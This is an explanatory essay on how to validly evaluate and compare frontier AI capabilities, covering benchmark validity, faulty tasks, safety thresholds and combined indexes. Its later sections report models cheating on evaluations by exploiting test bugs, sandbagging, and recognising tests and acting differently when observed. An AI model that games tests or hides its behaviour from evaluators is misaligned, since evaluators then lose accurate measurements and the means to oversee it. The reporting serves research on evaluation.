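# Comparing frontier AI models: why valid capability evaluations matter more as models improve, and how a range of tests can replace a single benchmark

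## What a capability evaluation measures and what makes it valid

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as solve a mathematics problem or repair a faulty program. Tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, are a separate category. Most published comparisons of models rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and testers run it on many models to compare their scores. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST says benchmarks are useful for testers who are short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose. Some evaluations involve people, such as uplift studies, which compare people working with a model to people working without one. These studies take longer than benchmarks but are closer to real use.

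Businesses use evaluation results to choose models, forecasters use them to extend trend lines, and Article 51 of the EU AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, as Anka Reuel's *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* points out. Developers also use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and then tests each new model for them.

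### From one task to a score

GSM8K, for example, is a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems. A problem might ask how many loaves a baker sells in a day if she sells 12 in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. The tester sends this to the model as a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to reply with only a number. The reply depends partly on settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, so the same model may answer 18 on one run and 24 on the next. GSM8K is scored by exact match, which means that a program compares each reply with a stored answer and the score is the share of replies that match. A model that writes "eighteen" could therefore lose the point even though its arithmetic is right.

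The harness is the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory during a test. For a word problem, it does little more than pass text between the tester and the model. It matters far more for an agent, a model that takes a series of actions to finish a job, because the harness determines which tools the agent has and how much of its earlier work it can look up. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, leaves agents out of its best-practice guide for automated tests, partly because harness design raises separate problems.

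So the percentage is a joint product of model, settings, harness, tasks and scoring rule, even though people usually quote it as a fact about the model. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, write this down as a sum. For task *i*,

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

φᵢ is the observed result and θᵢ is the model's true level on that task. The term s(xᵢ) is the shift from the wording of the question, r(h) is the shift from settings such as temperature, and g(c) is the shift from context, such as the harness's standing instructions. Only εᵢ is random noise. The dots stand for influences that nobody has listed yet.

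The shifts can be large enough to change how models rank. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their rankings with those in HELM, an older collection of results, and found only weak agreement on four benchmarks that score free-text answers by exact match. The likely cause is that HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not, though the comparison covers only three models.

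### Three steps from the score to a claim

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported 87% on GPQA as its evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. Reuel imagines three readers who all have to rely on that same figure. One wants to know whether the model reasons like a graduate student, another whether it can write a research paper, and a third whether it can help with high-school homework.

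A reader has to make up to three inferences to get from the score to any of these answers. The first is from the score to the model's performance on tasks of this kind. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions that the test could have used. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is too weak to support a conclusion, because a different sample of questions might have favoured the other model.

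The second inference is from performance on such tasks to the capability the tester names, and most problems arise here. "Reasoning" is what psychologists call a construct, meaning that nobody can measure it directly, so a tester has to define it and then find tasks that require it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe four levels: a loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument such as a benchmark, and the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument without defining the concept explicitly. Reuel doubts that GPQA supports the label Anthropic gave it, because the questions are multiple choice, cover only three fields and do not necessarily require reasoning.

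The last inference is from the capability to performance on real-world work. A model may reason well about chemistry and still write a poor paper, because a good paper also requires knowing which questions are worth asking and working consistently for weeks.

A claim needs more evidence the further it reaches beyond the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that succeeds on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is decent evidence that the model can solve textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it has human-expert reasoning in general. The paper concludes that an imperfect benchmark can still support a modest claim when it fails to support a broader one.

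### Validity and its kinds

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim someone draws from it. On this view, validity is a property of the inference. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, whom Salaudeen and colleagues quote, wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some theorists treat validity as a property of the test itself, but the professional bodies for educational and psychological testing side with Cronbach and Meehl. Their view also suits model comparison better, because buyers, regulators and developers draw different claims from the same scores.

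**Content validity** is the extent to which a test's tasks represent the whole of a capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems many testers reuse for AI. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not show that a model can handle large, awkward numbers, which a reader would probably count as part of mathematical ability.

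A test of reasoning should agree with other tests of reasoning (**convergent validity**) and agree less with tests of something else (**discriminant validity**). Desai and colleagues checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouping the benchmarks by the concept their makers had named, and comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models. Capability benchmarks for the same concept agreed well, but benchmarks for different concepts often agreed just as well. Reasoning tests in particular were barely distinguishable from knowledge tests.

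They then repeated the check on individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model with a single hidden ability behind both and another with a separate ability for each, and measured how well each version predicted answers they had held back. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge improved prediction by a negligible 0.011. The gain was 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal, which test opposite failings, so the method can detect a difference when there is a clear one.

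A striking example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reads carelessly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks (the average correlation was higher by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

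The overlap that Desai and colleagues found between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may come from the models as much as from the benchmarks. They did not remove the effect of general ability, which could raise a strong model's scores on every test. Calling the overlap a fault also requires a theory of how closely the two capabilities should be related. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) mainly calls for this kind of theory. A "nomological network" is a map of such expected relations, and researchers have not agreed on one for AI capabilities.

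**Criterion validity** concerns a practical question, whether the score predicts an outcome that matters. A company might ask whether models that score higher on a coding benchmark save its own engineers more hours, and it would have to measure both to find out. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if the prediction holds, the benchmark is valid for that use even while people still disagree about what "reasoning" is. Criterion validity is therefore an attractive way to avoid the second inference, but few testers have collected the outcome data. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence from Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them.

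### Exact and wrong

A test's precision, which is separate from its validity, is how small a difference between models it can detect, given the chance variation in its results. The standard error, the usual estimate of that variation, is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. For a score of 87% on 448 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly three points either way. A lead of one or two points on such a test may therefore be due to chance.

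Adding more questions narrows the interval but does not make the test more valid. If a tester expanded BBQ to 100,000 items of the same kind and ran each one ten times, she would know every model's accuracy to a fraction of a point, but the score would still be closer to a measure of reasoning than of bias. In Jo and Wilson's sum, repetition averages out εᵢ, but the other terms remain if every question has the same style and every run uses the same instructions. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) treats low validity as systematic error, which pushes a score away from the truth in a consistent direction.

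One source of such error is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that the tester thinks it worked out. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen without any cheating by developers, because public test questions spread across the internet, where training data comes from. Models have scored markedly lower on freshly written problems in the style of GSM8K than on the original. One remedy is to keep test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST announced a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its datasets out of developers' reach.

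Scores can also be too low. Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, suitable tools or more attempts. A model may score low because the tester did too little of this. The Frontier Model Forum says testers should also rule out that the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks under a working rule that the gap between the top model and the median model must be at least 0.05 on a normalized scale. That rule is too lenient for comparing leading models, because a benchmark could show a wide gap between the best model and the median while the top five all score 98%.

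### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues provide the best measure of how seriously researchers take validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and about its makers' claims.

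Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about two benchmarks in five with a definition that most researchers would accept. Evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure appears in 53.4% of the papers, and fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers cannot tell whether the ranking would hold with a different sample of questions.

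These figures are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample also stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that matter most for comparing current models. There is no obvious reason to think these unreviewed benchmarks are better on average.

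### Every score presupposes a theory

Jo and Wilson, in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, go further than the reviewers. They argue that inferring a capability from a benchmark always requires an assumption about what capability is, and that most testers leave this assumption unstated.

A plain average treats every question as equally informative about the model, an assumption that goes back to early twentieth-century test theory. Item response theory, which underlies much adaptive testing of students, instead assumes a hidden ability θ and gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(aθ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If two models each solve 80 out of 100 questions, their averages are the same. But if the first fails on questions that separate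 strong models from weak ones sharply, and the second fails on questions that hardly separate them, item response theory gives the second model a higher ability.

Other theories don't summarize ability in a single number. A cognitive diagnostic model lists the skills each question needs (3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction) and estimates which skills the AI model has mastered, allowing for slips and lucky guesses.

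To see whether the choice of theory matters in practice, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight language tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the results under four theories. The models ranked mostly the same under the average and item response theory, but one Qwen model with equal accuracy on two tasks had a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Estimates of "social reasoning" rose markedly when the theory included a separate skill for world knowledge, because some of the errors then counted against that skill. The experiment shows that a theory's assumptions can change the ability estimates, but because the models were small, it does not show how much they change the estimates for frontier models.

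Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers state what a higher score is supposed to mean, which skills the tasks involve and which sources of variation they held fixed. Testers then check whether their conclusion still holds under another plausible theory. Jo and Wilson accept that engineers can use a benchmark for quick iteration if it moves in step with their own judgment of progress. Their concern is that people far from the engineering team quote the scores as evidence about safety or general ability. They also largely concede that predicting real outcomes matters more than interpreting hidden skills, but argue that an explicit theory helps clarify what a score predicts.

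## Why faults in a test matter more as models improve

While AI models were weak, testers could use crude benchmarks because the flaws hardly affected their conclusions. There are four reasons to think the same flaws do more damage as models improve: faulty tasks make up a larger share of the failures, low scores no longer support claims that a model is harmless, stronger models can exploit a test or recognise that they are being tested, and scores may become a worse guide to performance in real work. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and they don't all affect the same conclusions.

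### Faulty tasks as a share of failures

Suppose a coding benchmark has 500 tasks, and the scoring program marks correct answers wrong in 25 of them. The numbers are invented, but auditors have found such faults in well-known coding and mathematics benchmarks. If the faulty tasks are as hard, on average, as the others, a model that can solve 60% of the tasks solves 300 but loses credit for 15 of them, so it scores 285 out of 500, or 57%. Only 15 of its 215 recorded failures (7%) are scoring errors, so a developer who reads through the failures will mostly find real mistakes by the model.

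With stronger models, the same 25 tasks account for most of the failures:

| Tasks the model can solve | Score | Recorded failures | Failures due to the fault | Share due to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 215 | 15 | 7% |
| 96% | 91.2% | 44 | 24 | 55% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 34.5 | 24.5 | 71% |

(The half tasks are averages.) The step from 96% to 98% halves the model's true errors, from 20 to 10, but its recorded failures fall by only about a fifth, from 44 to 34.5. Someone who sees only the scores might conclude that progress is slowing. And because no model can honestly score above 95% on this benchmark, a plateau there could be mistaken for a limit of the technology.

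If *p* is the share of tasks that the model can solve and *f* is the share of faulty tasks, the fault's share of the failures is

*pf* / (1 − *p* + *pf*)

This share rises with *p* and reaches 100% for a perfect model. It exceeds one half once *p* is above 1/(1 + *f*), which is about 95.2% if 5% of the tasks are faulty and 99.0% if 1% are. Removing some of the faulty tasks therefore delays the problem, but preventing it would require removing all of them.

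Faults that let wrong answers pass, however, matter less as models improve, unless a model starts to look for them. If the 25 tasks accepted any answer, the weakest of the three models would gain ten undeserved passes and score 62%, while the strongest would gain half a pass on average.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

For some years, the simplest argument for releasing a model was that it was too weak to do serious harm. In Transformer's 2025 news article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores as evidence that their models were safe. The reasoning was that a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help someone build a biological weapon.

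Even a very crude test can support that inference. The quiz covers only a small part of what a weapon-builder needs to know, but that part is necessary, so a model that lacks it is probably not much help. A pass is far less informative, because the model may still lack everything else, such as the practical judgment to guide someone through laboratory work. Once models pass the quiz, it no longer supports a claim that they are safe, but it does not establish that they are dangerous either.

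Models were already passing such tests when the article appeared. GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, came out in 2023, and models reached human level on it within a year. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Developers would then have to show that their safeguards could stop a capable model from doing harm.

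A crude test can also become inadequate for safety decisions as a model approaches a danger threshold, long before the model crosses it. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can solve 90% of the 500 tasks above. If a model scores 57%, its true rate is 60%, and the faulty tasks don't change the decision. If it scores 88%, it appears to be below the threshold, but its true rate is 92.6%. Poor elicitation and faults that reject correct answers both make a model look weaker than it is, so they make the company more likely to omit safeguards the model needs.

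Shlegeris's prediction has been roughly right for some dangers and premature for others. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had stopped relying on its strongest model's inability to do serious harm by August 2026. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes preliminary evidence that this model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI responded by confining work on Astra to more secure research environments. Google's position looks similar. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents for that model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company could not rule out various risk thresholds.

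The argument still holds for one other danger, the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control, but the evidence for it has changed. In late 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because it had measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) again concluded that the model it was evaluating, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not enable fully automated AI research, but this time it had no usable measurement of its own. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is one of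 the things an evaluator is supposed to catch.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Mowshowitz reviewed, also makes a claim of this kind. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work. Google presents this as a "holistic assessment", rather than inferring safety from one failed test.

### Tests that models exploit or recognise

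METR had no usable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. METR counts as cheating any attempt to raise a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. It detected more of this from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated on the same type of harness. The estimated time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

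| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far beyond the range that METR trusts |

Scoring the attempts as failures underrates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while scoring them as successes rewards it for finding shortcuts. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

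Even the model's rank is uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure over 270 hours would appear to put it well ahead of both.

It is plausible that this problem grows with capability, since a model needs some skill to find and use a flaw in a test. But one model with a record rate of cheating is not a trend. METR also believes that the rate depends on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a different set-up might have produced less of it. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

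METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If one of two models being compared has no detected cheating, it may have worked honestly or hidden its cheating better.

A model can also spoil a test by recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses this problem in tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it bypasses restrictions or misleads users, but part of its reasoning also applies to capability evaluations. More capable models are better at noticing inconsistent replies from tools, made-up data and obstacles that seem planted. According to OpenAI, one generation of models may find an environment realistic and the next may easily see that it is artificial. The test then becomes less valid even though its tasks haven't changed.

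Building tests from real material makes them harder for a model to recognize, but only partly solves the problem. OpenAI takes conversations from actual use, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. Agents also need tools, so a separate model simulates the tools' replies from a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. Any inconsistency in those replies can still reveal that it is a test.

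When a model recognizes a test, testers cannot easily correct for it, because the effect is hard to predict. In one OpenAI study, models that often engaged in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. In a capability evaluation, a model that recognizes the test might hold back or try unusually hard, and OpenAI's study does not address how often that happens. Mowshowitz also reports much higher test awareness in Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence about whether it affected the results.

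OpenAI combines fixed tests with two other sources of evidence. It monitors models during training and internal use, which shows how they behave on real work, but models are hard to compare this way because the users and tasks keep changing. It also has AI auditors search for rare failures by repeatedly altering tasks and environments. When the auditors find a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI writes new tests to fill it.

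### Scores and real work

Benchmark makers prefer tasks that a program can check, because checking by hand is slow and expensive. Developers have a similar reason to prefer them in training. Models may therefore get most of their practice on the kind of work found in benchmarks, and improve more slowly at work with vague instructions and no answer key. Anecdotes suggest this is happening. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, relays complaints that Gemini 4 does worse in real use than its impressive scores suggest.

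In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam provides more systematic evidence by comparing benchmark trends with records of how AI agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. He uses the time horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. On METR's benchmark tasks, this horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

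Naam estimates the time horizons of newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Among the models that METR has tested, a gain of about five points on this index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. In the companies' records, Naam finds that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimates from benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development, originally overshot the real figures by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that the gap with OpenAI's data widened between June and October.

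OpenAI says that for its September report, it used an AI classifier to sort researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories (69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building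 research infrastructure). The article also notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to fix.

These figures support Naam's main point that a time horizon on a benchmark is not the length of job a company can safely hand to an agent. They are much weaker evidence for the size of the gap, partly because METR and the companies may measure human time differently. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam acknowledges that METR expected a specialist to be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such a specialist and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold.

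The 80% standard also makes the result sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil, which are the real-world equivalent of faulty benchmark tasks. If 15% of researchers' requests were too ambiguous for anyone to fulfil, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but the right size for this adjustment is uncertain. At a success rate of about one half, OpenAI's figures suggest tasks of around two hours, about eight times Naam's 16 minutes.

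It is also unclear whether the gap is widening at every success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed a larger share of four- to eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had of tasks half as long in March (23%). So the length of task that they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling of task length, that rate implies that task lengths roughly triple in seven months, which is compatible with OpenAI's data.

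However, some of OpenAI's improvement may not be real. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate would rise without any better model if researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, but it would understate the improvement if they moved on to messier tasks.

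A tool with a low success rate can also be very useful, because a researcher can discard a bad attempt and try again. Infobae reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. The poll is small and its respondents work for the model's maker, but it is evidence of value that an 80% standard doesn't capture.

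Evidence from a third company, Anthropic, suggests that AI already contributes a lot to research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises the findings of METR's investigation of the company in autumn 2026. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

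This does not refute Naam, because the rate of progress comes from a capability index, and such indexes are based on the benchmarks he distrusts. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs may explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic had METR redact some key findings and has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

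### When the order of models is enough

A flawed test can still rank models correctly, which is the strongest objection to this argument. In the 500-task example, the strongest model beats the second by 1.9 points, and on a faultless benchmark the gap would be 2. The 25 faulty tasks badly distort the error rates but hardly affect the gap between the models.

OpenAI's study of warnings offers some evidence for this. The test's results did not match how models behaved in production, but models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. OpenAI concluded that the test remained useful for comparing models. This is encouraging but limited evidence for capability evaluations, because the study concerned behaviour and the post does not give the strength of the relationship.

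The models' order is reliable only if the faults affect them all in much the same way. Suppose the model that can solve 96% of the tasks has also memorised, from its training data, the answers the scoring program accepts on 12 of the 25 faulty tasks. Its score rises to 93.6%, above the better model's 93.1%. If the other model scored 57%, those 12 tasks would not change the order. Leading models often have similar scores, so a fault that favours one can easily reverse their order, as cheating may have done with GPT-5.6 Sol.

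A ranking is enough for a company choosing between two models at the same price for the same work, or for a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the last. But if one model costs twice as much, the buyer needs to know how many errors the extra money prevents. In the example above, she would conclude from the scores that it prevents about a fifth of errors, when it prevents half.

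Forecasters need magnitudes as well. The highest of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress, so a forecaster could get very different dates from the same test runs.

Decisions about dangerous capabilities depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they require a more accurate test the closer the model is to it. A ranking can help if evaluators have good reason to think that one model is below the threshold, because a model that ranks lower is probably below it too. METR reasoned in roughly this way when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This reasoning does not work for a model that is clearly ahead of all the others, so its evaluators need a test that is accurate near the threshold.

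## Deciding whether a single number can rank the models

When Google released Gemini 3, its launch table showed the model first on 19 benchmarks. Few readers can weigh that many results at once. One combined number would be easier to use, and it could keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate. Whether it would rank the models correctly depends on how closely the benchmarks agree and why.

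### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks are meant to test different things. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The data came from a collection of 39 benchmarks, limited to those from 2023 or later and to models with at least eight scores.

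A single weighted sum captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the largest were fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Only one other sum was distinguishable from what random data would produce, and only barely. Models with high values on it do well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest values, so Epoch AI named this sum "Claudiness".

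Half is a lot for one number to capture, but the analysis may overstate the agreement because most models had not taken every test. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models.

Better evidence comes from testing whether a single number predicts METR's time horizons. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They fitted the relationship between that number and the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The combined number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. METR's tasks are themselves a benchmark, so this result shows agreement between tests, not success at real work.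 Still, the combined number carries more information than a typical single benchmark.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common pattern. Models may have one underlying ability that raises every score as it improves, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters to someone choosing a model for unusual work. A high overall score is a good sign even for untested tasks if one ability underlies them all, but if developers have to train each skill separately, it is a good sign only for the skills they chose. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for separate skills, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

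### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. By mid-2026 Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks in it. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

This is close to the formula of item response theory, but applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how fast the score rises with capability. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

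The slope depends on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and the test separates models finely near that difficulty but hardly at all elsewhere. If their difficulty varies a lot, the test covers a wider range of models, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

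A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method relies on models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks.

An invented example shows how the linking works. Model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 90%. Model B has taken only a hard one and scored 30%. Model C has taken both, scoring 95% on the easy benchmark and 40% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, then:

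- C's capability is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
- The hard benchmark's difficulty is 2.94 − ln(0.40/0.60) = 3.35.
- A's capability is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20.
- B's capability is 3.35 + ln(0.30/0.70) = 2.50.

So B ranks above A, although A's score is three times B's. The formula also predicts that A would get about 24% on the hard benchmark.

In the same example, an error in one benchmark can also distort the estimate for a model that never took it. Suppose C should have scored 97% on the easy benchmark but lost two points to faulty tasks. Correcting the score raises the hard benchmark's difficulty to 3.88 and B's capability to 3.03, so B's lead over A nearly triples, from 0.31 to 0.84, even though B never took the easy benchmark. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, which reduces such errors, but a small fault near the top of a saturated benchmark still moves the estimates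 substantially.

The units are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and flatten the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results.

The table below, with figures from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, shows why an index is useful over long periods. OTIS Mock AIME imitates the AIME mathematics competition, and a dash means the dataset has no score.

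| Model | Release | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 98.4 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| o4-mini (high) | April 2025 | 143.5 | – | 82% | 17% |
| o3 (high) | April 2025 | 144.3 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | August 2025 | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 149.6 | – | 91% | 27% |

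No benchmark here covers the whole range of models. GSM8K separates Llama 2-7B from GPT-4 but leaves little room for scores above GPT-4's, while the competition problems were almost useless for comparing models as weak as GPT-4. The index puts all six models on one scale, and their broad order is uncontroversial.

The order of models with similar scores is much less convincing. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, and o3 is ahead by 0.7 points, which is less than three weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year. But o4-mini is clearly ahead on FrontierMath. GPT-5 ranks slightly higher at its medium reasoning setting than at its high setting, although the high setting did better on both mathematics tests. The other benchmarks may explain that, but differences of half a point probably mean very little.

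### What the common factor reflects

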